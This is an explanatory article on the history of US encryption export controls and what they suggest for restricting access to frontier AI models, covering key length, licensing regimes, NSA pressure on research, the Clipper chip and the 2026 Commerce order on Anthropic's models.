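# Encryption export controls and their lessons for restricting access to frontier AI

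## What does it mean to export-control encryption or an AI model?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States used them to limit the spread of strong encryption, which even a well-funded attacker such as an intelligence agency cannot break in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models for the first time. Its order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

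### Encryption and key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret can read it. It needs an algorithm, which is a fixed series of mathematical steps, and a key, which is a number that the users can change. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives a simple example in which the sender numbers the letters of the alphabet and adds 1 to each number. The algorithm is addition, the key is 1, and the recipient subtracts 1 to recover the message. Designers assume that an eavesdropper will eventually learn the algorithm, so the protection has to come from the key alone.

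The toy cipher fails because it has so few keys. With an alphabet of 31 characters, an eavesdropper needs to try only 30 keys. Real keys are strings of bits (ones and zeros), and the key length is the number of bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work as trying every 40-bit key.

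Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message in about a month by trying every key. At that rate, the same computer would have needed some 5,500 years for a 56-bit key. An agency with 65,536 such computers could have divided the keys among them and finished in about a month, so a key can be long enough to stop a curious neighbour but too short to stop a government. Searching for a 128-bit key takes 2^72 (nearly five sextillion) times as much work as searching for a 56-bit key, which puts it out of anyone's reach.

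This arithmetic assumes that the algorithm has no flaw that would let an attacker skip the search, and it covers only the message in transit. The National Research Council's panel warned that an attacker who cannot break the encryption may break into a computer at either end, or bribe the person who runs it.

Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to hold the same key, and somebody had to carry it from one to the other in secret. A network of 1,000 people who all want to talk privately needs 499,500 keys, one for each pair. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed public-key encryption, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message, but only the private key decrypts it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The best-known version relies on the fact that multiplying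 two large prime numbers is easy for a computer, but recovering them from the product is very hard. People who have never met can therefore communicate securely, and internet commerce depends on this. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, describe how most systems combine the two methods, using a shared key to encrypt the data and public-key encryption to manage the shared key. The two kinds of key need different lengths to provide the same security, and Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit shared key with a public key of roughly 650 bits.

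### The two export lists

After the Second World War, the United States had two export regimes. The State Department controlled military goods through the munitions list, and the Commerce Department kept a separate list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The distinction was not always clear. Diffie and Landau give the example of the Boeing 707, an airliner whose military versions served as tankers and spy planes. The government let foreign airlines buy it because refusing would have crippled a civilian trade. Encryption, by contrast, had few buyers other than governments in the 1950s, so all of it went on the munitions list. It stayed there long after banks and computer companies had begun to need it.

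The choice of list mattered a great deal to sellers. An exporter of munitions generally needed a separate license for each sale, naming the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, often longer than a business would wait for a whole computer system, and a software company that sold through dealers might not know who its final customers were. The National Research Council compared the two regimes as they stood in 1996. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to defend its licensing decisions in court. Commerce had 120 days to decide, could refuse only for specific reasons, such as a high likelihood that the goods would end up in a banned country, and was subject to judicial review. Many goods on the Commerce list could be exported without prior approval.

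The regimes also differed over foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable product from another country. The law required the Commerce Department to consider it. The State Department could ignore it, and the munitions law did not require officials to consider whether a ban was likely to work. They could block an export they judged militarily unwise even if the customer would then buy the same thing from a European firm.

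Once officials accepted that some encryption was civilian, they tried to distinguish it from military encryption by its strength. Diffie and Landau object that encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. In practice, officials nonetheless used key length as the test. From 1992, mass-market software with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce list, and American companies began to sell export-grade encryption, which was deliberately weakened so that it could be sold abroad. Most other commercial encryption moved to the Commerce list in 1996.

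The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now administers the dual-use rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can publish a rule that binds everyone, or write privately to a single company to say that a given export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says BIS has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before imposing public restrictions. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a letter.

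Technology can be exported without leaving the country. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also the release of controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export, and it is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An employer that lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read controlled chip designs in California has therefore exported them to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain kinds of protected status. It also leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, so a foreign employee may use a program without being allowed to read its source code.

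A ban by one country achieves little if its allies sell the same goods, so for most of the Cold War the Western allies coordinated their bans through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Founded in 1949, it existed mainly to keep militarily useful goods out of the Soviet bloc, though members often needed approval to sell to each other as well. CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to wind it up, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994, according to the official history of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), including some former Eastern bloc countries. Members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales. Each government then applies the lists under its own laws and at its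 own discretion. Governments used that discretion very differently on encryption in the 1990s, when Denmark had no controls and France restricted even domestic use.

### What an AI control can target

A control on an AI model can apply to the model's weights, to use of the model over the internet, or to particular answers it gives.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that the holder can modify the model for malicious purposes or study it to build a rival. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the possible targets for export controls, weights are the most like an encryption program on a disk, because the exporter hands over a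 complete working copy and then has no control over it. They were also the first target regulators chose, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it.

Most frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are instead offered through hosted access. The model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, the user sends a request, and only the answer travels back. Whether this is an export is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred.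 Companies have relied on those opinions since. The June 2026 letter took the opposite view and treated access to the two models as requiring a license.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the point by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. Mayer Brown, a law firm, takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) made a weaker claim when it announced the Senate version, saying that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

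Remote access to a finished model also differs from remote access to chips, which a customer can rent to train or run its own model. BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule regulates the chip, a physical object that has to be shipped, so it does not settle whether a conversation with a model is an export.

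The third possible target is the output, the text or code that a model produces for a particular user. Existing law may already apply to it. Both regimes control technical information by its content, and the *Just Security* article argues that a missile-guidance schematic is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce controlled information, working with an expert who had once classified munitions for the State Department. They asked plain questions of publicly available models from four leading US developers, without trying to bypass the safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of the munitions list. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is a proof of concept and does not measure how much harm the answers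 could do.

If a model's output is an export, someone must be the exporter. The foreign user is the recipient, so Just Security's contributors assign that role to the company that built and deployed the model, and they note that civil liability does not depend on intent. The company would have a hard time complying. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document falls under the rules, and the answer changes with the reader's nationality and location, which users can fake. The same passage might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in Texas, and be forbidden to a Russian in Moscow. The rules have exclusions for published information, which many answers only repeat, but these exclusions protect the company less when a model combines scattered facts into something that no single source contained. The company's foreign employees may also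 draw controlled answers from an unreleased model that has fewer safeguards than the public version.

### Timeline, 1976 to 2026

- 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key encryption.
- 1977: The US government adopts the Data Encryption Standard, which has a 56-bit key, to protect its own sensitive but unclassified information.
- 1991: The programmer Philip Zimmermann releases PGP, an e-mail encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules permit, and it spreads over the internet.
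- 1992: The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agrees with the software industry on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.
- 1993: The Clinton administration proposes the Clipper system, a form of key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of users' keys so that the authorities can decrypt their messages.
- 1994: CoCom dissolves.
- 1996: The Wassenaar Arrangement begins work. President Clinton moves most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list.
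- 1998: Washington frees products with keys of up to 56 bits from most restrictions.
- 1999: A federal appeals court rules for Daniel Bernstein, who claims a free-speech right to publish encryption code, then withdraws the opinion for a rehearing that never takes place.
- 2000: New Commerce rules, in force from January, drop key length as a major test of what companies may export.
- 2018: Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act.
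- 2025: The Biden administration issues its rule on model weights in January. In May the Trump administration announces that it will rescind the rule.
- June 2026: Commerce orders Anthropic on June 12 to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and withdraws the license requirement on June 30, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.
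- November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect on November 19.

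## Why did the US government restrict strong encryption?

The main reason was intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States, and its officials feared that good public encryption would make both jobs harder. In the 1990s, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also argued that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps.

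### The NSA and outside research, 1975 to 1980

Until the 1970s, few people outside the NSA worked on cryptography. In 1975, the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for civilian use. IBM had developed the algorithm, and the NSA recommended changes. The key went from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 bits in the final standard, so critics suspected that the NSA had weakened it on purpose. A Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. According to the National Research Council, some of the NSA's changes seem to have strengthened the algorithm against differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that was not widely known at the time. The fairly short key still favored attackers with a great many computers, who could search for it by trial and error.

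The NSA had helped to shape DES, but it had no such role in public-key encryption, which academics developed in the open. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was about to hold a symposium that included papers by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford. A letter arrived warning that the authors and the society could face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the letter's writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The session went ahead at Cornell University on October 10, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Faculty advisers presented some of the students' papers so that the universities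 would stand behind them if the government prosecuted, but it took no action.

Meyer argued that an American who publishes a technical paper is exporting its contents, because foreigners can read it. If that were right, the munitions rules would apply to ordinary academic work.

Patent law gave the NSA a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes that disclosing it would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed it with anyone outside the federal government. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, states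 that the order gave no reason, no end date and no means of appeal. Davida told the committee that his department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked, and that he was supposed to name the recipients. At about the same time the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two co-inventors, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios.

After protests and press coverage, the Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his staff split over whether the scrambler was a threat, and said that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security." The NSA then required a board of senior staff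 to agree to any new order, and by 1980 only seven orders were in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

The NSA also put pressure on research funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that a presidential directive gave their agency control over cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already looked for a law reserving such research to the NSA and found none. Its staff agreed to send grant proposals to the NSA for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the prime-number method of public-key encryption, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. Inman telephoned him the next day to say that the NSA wanted to pay for the work. Adleman declined because he did not know what would happen if the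 agency tried to classify his results and he refused.

The foundation funded him that December after all, on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his colleague Ronald Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant. The House Committee on Government Operations found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA authority over public cryptography research.

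### Inman's case for limits

Inman gave the first press interview by an NSA director in October 1978 and made his case at length in a speech the following January. He warned that if American scholars published new ways of breaking ciphers, foreign governments might learn that their systems were weak and replace them. He also warned that scholars might discover and publish the principles behind the NSA's equipment, which would help foreign codebreakers attack American communications.

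The second danger was greater because governments keep cipher equipment for so long. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030, and that some machines still in service dated from shortly after the Second World War. A theoretical advance could therefore shorten the life of equipment that the government expected to use for decades.

Inman thought civilian research could benefit the government as well as business, and he did not want to stop it. He was more willing to restrict exports of equipment and closely related technical data than publication inside the United States. He said any domestic limits should cover only a core of information likely to harm national security. He also said the government should bear the burden of proof, obtain a court's approval, and promptly compensate anyone who lost money as a result. These were substantial concessions,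 because under the secrecy act the agency needed only its director's opinion.

The weak point in Inman's case was that the harm lay mostly in the future. He told the House committee in 1980 that public research had so far produced no ideas that were new to the government. His staff worried about what the same researchers might do over the next ten years. Such a forecast is hard to test, but waiting for proof is risky because nobody can recall a paper once it is published.

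Davida, who testified alongside him, doubted that anyone could separate dangerous applications from basic research. He said a programmer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. The historian David Kahn told the same hearing that trying to police ideas would do the country more harm than good. Too much secrecy about encryption could also leave the country less safe. Businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications, and Wallerstein notes that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with their data. Strong encryption was one defense against such tampering.

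### Voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted power over cryptography research similar to the government's power over nuclear research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is "born classified," so it is legally secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a study group to look for a compromise on cryptography. Its nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators.

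At the group's first meeting, in March 1980, the NSA's lawyer suggested that members provisionally accept that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. They would have to take this on faith because the evidence was classified and they had no clearances. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without deciding whether such a system was desirable. They then rejected a compulsory version, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

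The group recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with any request for changes, deletions or delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary system could be the first step to a compulsory one.

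By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The review system was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council reported that the NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years. The council saw no sign of lasting damage to academic research.

Voluntary review was helped by the field's small size. A few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to judge them. Even so, NSA officials feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, could slip through, particularly because authors submitted to the journal and the agency at the same time. Authors could also choose not to submit their papers for review at all.

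Diffie and Landau consider the attempt to win legal control over research a dramatic failure. But officials could still control the sale of finished products, and export licensing became their main tool.

### Why weak encryption also worried the NSA

Even 40-bit products could hinder surveillance, although the NSA had far more computing power than the personal computers that needed a month to break one message. Before it breaks any codes, an agency that intercepts huge volumes of traffic has to decide within a fraction of a second whether each message is worth recording, and Diffie and Landau explain that encryption interferes with this sorting.

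An agency with the power of a million such personal computers could try every 40-bit key in about two and a half seconds, which is fast enough for a message it already knows to be important. But at that rate it could decrypt only about 33,000 messages a day, and it could not tell beforehand which ones were worth decrypting.

Encryption became a bigger obstacle to surveillance as more people used it. When few people encrypt their messages, an intelligence agency can treat encryption as a sign that a message is interesting and record it. Once many people do, encrypted messages fill the agency's storage and the interesting ones are hidden among them. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, thought that even weak encryption on a few percent of the world's communications would have been a formidable barrier. This was a serious argument for restricting mass-market software, and it explains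 why officials could regard allowing exports of encryption up to 40 bits as a real concession.

It also gave the NSA an answer to the objection that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. William Crowell, the agency's deputy director, accepted in 1997 that foreign companies sold it and that anyone could download it. But he argued that few businesses would trust a program from the internet, and that most would want the support that American firms could best provide. According to *The Encryption Debate* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, NSA officials expected American products to become the world standard. People still used ordinary telephones for sensitive calls because they were convenient, although more secure systems existed. On this view, the controls could achieve much of their purpose by keeping strong encryption out of the products that most people used without thinking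 about it, even if some determined buyers still obtained it.

### What reading foreign traffic was worth

The government could point to the Second World War, when American codebreakers discovered Japan's plan to attack Midway Island and helped win a crucial naval battle. Best notes that many observers believe such work shortened the war by at least a year. Officials said much less about codebreaking in the decades since.

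One of the most productive later operations involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the details in 2020, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories. According to the Post, at times in the 1980s roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. The United States used them to monitor Iran during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and passed intelligence about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never bought the machines.

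The operation shows how much the United States gained when other governments relied on encryption it could read. American export rules did not make the operation possible, since the machines came from Switzerland and the agencies had sabotaged them. It depended on customers who could not easily make or check their own equipment. Cheap, well-tested software with strong encryption would have given them an alternative, so the NSA had good reason to delay such software.

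### The police argument

The police wanted to listen to particular suspects with a court's permission. The FBI credited wiretaps with stopping a Chicago gang from shooting down an airliner in the United States on behalf of the Libyan government. It also cited an investigation of defense contract fraud that relied heavily on wiretaps and led to 65 convictions and more than $250 million in fines and recoveries. The National Research Council repeated these cases in *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of its 1996 report, and explained why other methods were poor substitutes. Defense lawyers can attack an informant's credibility, but a recording of a defendant describing the crime is much harder to dispute. Planting a hidden microphone puts an agent at physical risk.

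American courts approved only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, each covering some 2,500 conversations. Critics doubted that the cases matched the FBI's rhetoric. Most federal orders concerned drugs and gambling, and in 1988 none involved arson, explosives or weapons. Preventing a single attack could justify a great deal of wiretapping, but the dramatic examples were not typical. The council's panel suspected that the public debate had focused on the wrong problem. Police seize records far more often than they tap telephones, so encrypted files might hinder them more than encrypted calls.

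By 1998 investigators had encountered encrypted communications in between 500 and 1,000 criminal cases over a few years, and the number was growing by an estimated 50 to 100 percent a year. Encryption had not ruined all of these cases, but the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, warned Congress that year that unbreakable encryption would "ultimately devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism."

Export controls were poorly suited to this problem, because an American drug dealer could legally buy encryption of any strength from an American shop. To close this gap, Freeh asked Congress in September 1997 to require that encryption sold inside the United States include key recovery, a newer name for key escrow. The Clinton administration did not adopt the proposal. The House Intelligence Committee went further than the administration that month with an amendment that would have banned the sale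 of any product that did not give authorized officials immediate access to the decrypted text, but Congress did not pass it.

### Was domestic use also a target?

Although the export rules officially concerned foreigners, Diffie and Landau argue that by the 1990s the government was using them at least as much for their effect at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. If it also sold a stronger version at home, it had to pay to develop and maintain two products that worked together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the inferior one. Many companies would find it easier to sell the weaker version to everyone. The government could therefore limit encryption at home without asking Congress for a law it was unlikely to get.

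Their reasoning is plausible, but they infer the policy's purpose from its effects, and officials may foresee an effect without seeking it. Freeh's proposal is better evidence because it shows that the head of the FBI wanted domestic limits, though the administration's refusal to back him shows that others disagreed. The Clipper scheme of 1993 is stronger evidence still. The White House called it voluntary in an announcement quoted by USACM (1994), a policy committee of American computer scientists, but the National Research Council found that it was partly intended to forestall a mass market in encrypted telephones that would block wiretaps. At least part of the government therefore wanted to shape domestic use, but this does not establish that the government kept the export rules for that reason.

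Diffie and Landau also suggest that officials stressed crime because it was easier to discuss than foreign spying. Most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly, and governments do not like to talk about such spying. No one publicly defended terrorists, drug dealers or pedophiles. But once officials had justified their policy by the needs of the police, they had to design it for court-ordered access to particular suspects' communications. That was of little use to an agency that wanted to search foreign traffic secretly and in bulk, and Diffie and Landau say the intelligence agencies became less vocal in their support for the policy.

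### What the public could not see

The public could check the police argument fairly well against court statistics and trial records, but it had to take much of the intelligence argument on trust. Inman told the House committee in 1980 that publications in the United States had already caused the country to lose vital intelligence, and that the House Intelligence Committee had seen documented instances, which he could not describe in open session. In 1998 Best was still telling Congress that nobody could fully analyze the need for signals intelligence in public.

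The government had a good reason for secrecy, because naming a cipher that the NSA had broken would prompt its users to replace it. But the secrecy also prevented outsiders from judging whether the government's case for restrictions was strong or exaggerated. Besides intelligence, the government withheld legal advice from the Justice Department, which told the White House in May 1978 that the munitions rules were unconstitutional where they restrained the publication of privately developed cryptographic ideas. By mid-September 1980 the public members of the study group on voluntary review had still not received a copy of this advice.

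People with access to classified information disagreed about whether to restrict encryption. In 1996, a National Research Council panel, 13 of whose 16 members had received security clearances, concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. In 1997, after briefings by the NSA and other agencies, two House committees took a bill that would have lifted most export controls and rewrote it to impose restrictions instead.

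## Who could get strong encryption under the rules?

By the middle of 1997, anyone in the United States could legally use strong encryption, and many banks, police forces and American-owned companies abroad could buy products well above the 40-bit limit. Ordinary foreign customers could usually buy only 40-bit products. Access depended on the buyer's location, type of organization and intended use, and on what the seller had promised the government.

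| Buyer or use | Encryption available in mid-1997 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the United States or Canada | Any strength | None |
| The general public in most other countries | 40 bits | One government review of the product |
| Foreign customers of a firm that promised to develop key recovery | 56 bits | Progress reports every six months |
| Foreign buyers of products with key recovery | Any strength | An approved party holds a spare key |
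| Banks and their customers | Any strength | The product handles only financial transactions |
| Foreign police forces, subsidiaries of US companies and similar customers | Often 56 bits, sometimes more | A license from the government |

### Inside the United States

Americans could make, import, buy and use any encryption. A company that made it only for the domestic market still had to register with the State Department, which wanted to know who was in the business, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996).

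The internet made it hard to confine a product to Americans. In March 1994, the State Department advised a lawyer that encryption software could go on an American server if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach it. Alternatively, the operator could change the file's name every few minutes and post the current name beside a notice reserving the software for American and Canadian use. The advice did not bind the department. Netscape was more cautious with its web browser. The boxed version sold in American shops had 128-bit encryption, but the version that anyone could download had only export-grade encryption. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get.

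Taking encryption software abroad on a laptop counted as an export, even on a business trip, and until February 1996 an American who did so needed a temporary license. A new exemption then covered personal use, provided that travelers kept the software with them or locked it in a hotel room or safe. They also had to keep a record of each trip for five years.

### The 40-bit deal of 1992

Officials began easing the licensing rules in 1983 by letting one license cover sales to many customers. By 1990, the Commerce Department had taken over regulating products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering, since these did not hide the content of messages. Software that did hide message content was still hard to sell abroad. According to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), the NSA had even blocked exports of antivirus programs.

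In July 1992, the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the NSA. Under it, the State Department would let companies export mass-market programs that used either of two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys of up to 40 bits. Both ciphers belonged to RSA Data Security, which kept their workings secret, so a software maker that wanted quick approval had to buy a license from RSA. The computer company NeXT had a stronger cipher, but Garfinkel, in *NSA allows encryption*, doubted that NeXT would be able to export it. Companies still could not export mass-market software that used DES, the government's own standard.

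To be approved, a program had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and it could not run the same data through both ciphers. The State Department also sent the program's maker sample data and a random key, and the maker had to return the correctly encrypted data to show that the program used the approved cipher properly. The department published these conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

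Officials also tried to stop customers from turning a weak product into a strong one. They usually moved only a program's object code to the Commerce list and kept the source code, which is easier to modify, on the munitions list. They treated even a program with no encryption as a munition if it had a "socket" where users could plug in their own encryption.

The National Research Council's panel found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Eugene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, suspected that the NSA either wanted encryption to be expensive and hard to use or knew how to break the approved ciphers. Many outsiders reasoned that the NSA would never approve anything it could not easily defeat. The panel objected that this reasoning would rule out any agreement between government and industry, because users would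 take approval itself as proof of weakness. But the suspicion was reasonable in this case, since academics were breaking 40-bit keys by 1995.

Under the deal, once a product had passed its review, the company could sell it widely without a State Department license for each sale, so officials no longer chose the customers. In return, the NSA got a limit on how strong the encryption in American software could be for ordinary foreign buyers.

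### Licenses for trusted customers

For encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, the government considered who was buying. In a November 1996 memo, *Non-Key Recovery Exports After Two Years*, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, counted about 2,500 individual licenses and 500 bulk licenses a year for such products. The sales were mostly of communications equipment and were worth several hundred million dollars a year. The buyers included police departments, fire services, banks, foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and allied agencies that did the same work as the NSA. The NSA decided which products and kinds of customer qualified, and it required exporters to list their sales every year.

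Reinsch considered these sales safe because the buyers were friendly and the authorities had other ways to get information from them. The exporters also cooperated when the NSA reviewed their products. By this reasoning, strong encryption was dangerous only if the wrong people had it, and officials believed they could identify those people.

Much of the practice was unwritten. The government generally approved strong encryption for companies under American control, but sellers often could not find out in advance whether a foreign customer qualified. One multinational had customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied its paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the site did not easily fit the practice. Another company asked to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices.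 Officials told it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

Banks had the most generous terms. The State Department had long exempted products that served only banking or money transactions, whatever their strength. National security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed good protection, and banks were the main buyers of encryption when the exemption began. In May 1997, the Commerce Department announced it would also allow exports of home-banking software with keys of any length, without requiring key recovery. *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a Commerce Department report covering 1997, explains that banks already had legal duties to provide information and had reliably answered authorized requests from the police. The bank still had a readable record of each payment that encryption hid from eavesdroppers.

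The exception grew in September 1998, when new rules let American companies sell strong encryption to financial institutions in 45 countries without individual licenses. According to the 1999 edition of *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, those countries were home to the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 percent of its financial institutions.

### How a browser switched to 128 bits

In June 1997, Netscape and Microsoft received permission to sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions, as O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography* recounts. That left a practical problem. A bank could install strong encryption on its own computers, but its foreign customers had export-grade browsers, and both ends of a connection must use the same cipher. The solution was Server-Gated Cryptography, which Netscape called International Step-Up. The companies put a 128-bit cipher into the export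 browser but made the browser keep it switched off for most websites. A connection went as follows:

1. The browser contacted the website and listed the ciphers it was willing to use. An export browser listed only the weak ones.
2. The website sent its certificate, a digital document in which a specialized company, known as a certificate authority, vouches for the site's identity.
3. The browser checked whether the certificate was of a special type and whether it came from one of the few authorities allowed to issue that type.
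4. If so, the browser began the negotiation again and offered its strong ciphers. Microsoft's browsers sent the new list as soon as they had checked the certificate, while Netscape's first completed the weak connection and then renegotiated it.
5. The website chose a 128-bit cipher, and the two sides used it for the rest of the session.

If a website had an ordinary certificate, the connection stayed weak. The same browser on the same computer in Brazil would therefore use 128-bit encryption for a bank and 40-bit encryption for a newspaper. Customers could not request stronger encryption, because eligibility depended on the website.

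At first only financial organizations could get the special certificates. In 1999 the list grew to include online merchants, health care organizations and insurance companies, and the restriction ended in January 2000. Until then, private certificate authorities applied much of the government's policy by checking who was eligible, similar to how AI companies now vet organizations for trusted access to their models. Browsers recognized only a few issuers, so those issuers could charge a premium for the certificates, and some kept doing so long after any browser needed them.

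The arrangement differed from ordinary export control because the strong cipher had already left the country and was on millions of foreigners' computers. The restriction depended on a check inside software that the customer possessed.

### The Clipper chip

All these arrangements restricted who could have strong encryption. In 1993, the Clinton administration tried to make it available to everyone, in a form the authorities could still decrypt, with the Clipper chip. The chip was for telephones, and related devices would later protect computer communications. Its cipher had an 80-bit key, which takes about 17 million times as much work to find by trial and error as a 56-bit DES key.

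Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. Neither agency could work out the key from its part alone.

At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. Each chip then sent a short data field along with the encrypted speech, containing the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police needed a court order to listen. They intercepted the field, read the serial number with special equipment, and asked both agencies for their parts of that chip's permanent key. They could then combine the parts to recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

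Splitting the key meant that no agency could eavesdrop alone. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so the split offered less protection against a government determined to abuse the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could defeat the data field and keep the chip's strong encryption while denying officials access. The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard that year, but Diffie and Landau report that it attracted few users.

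### 56 bits in exchange for key recovery

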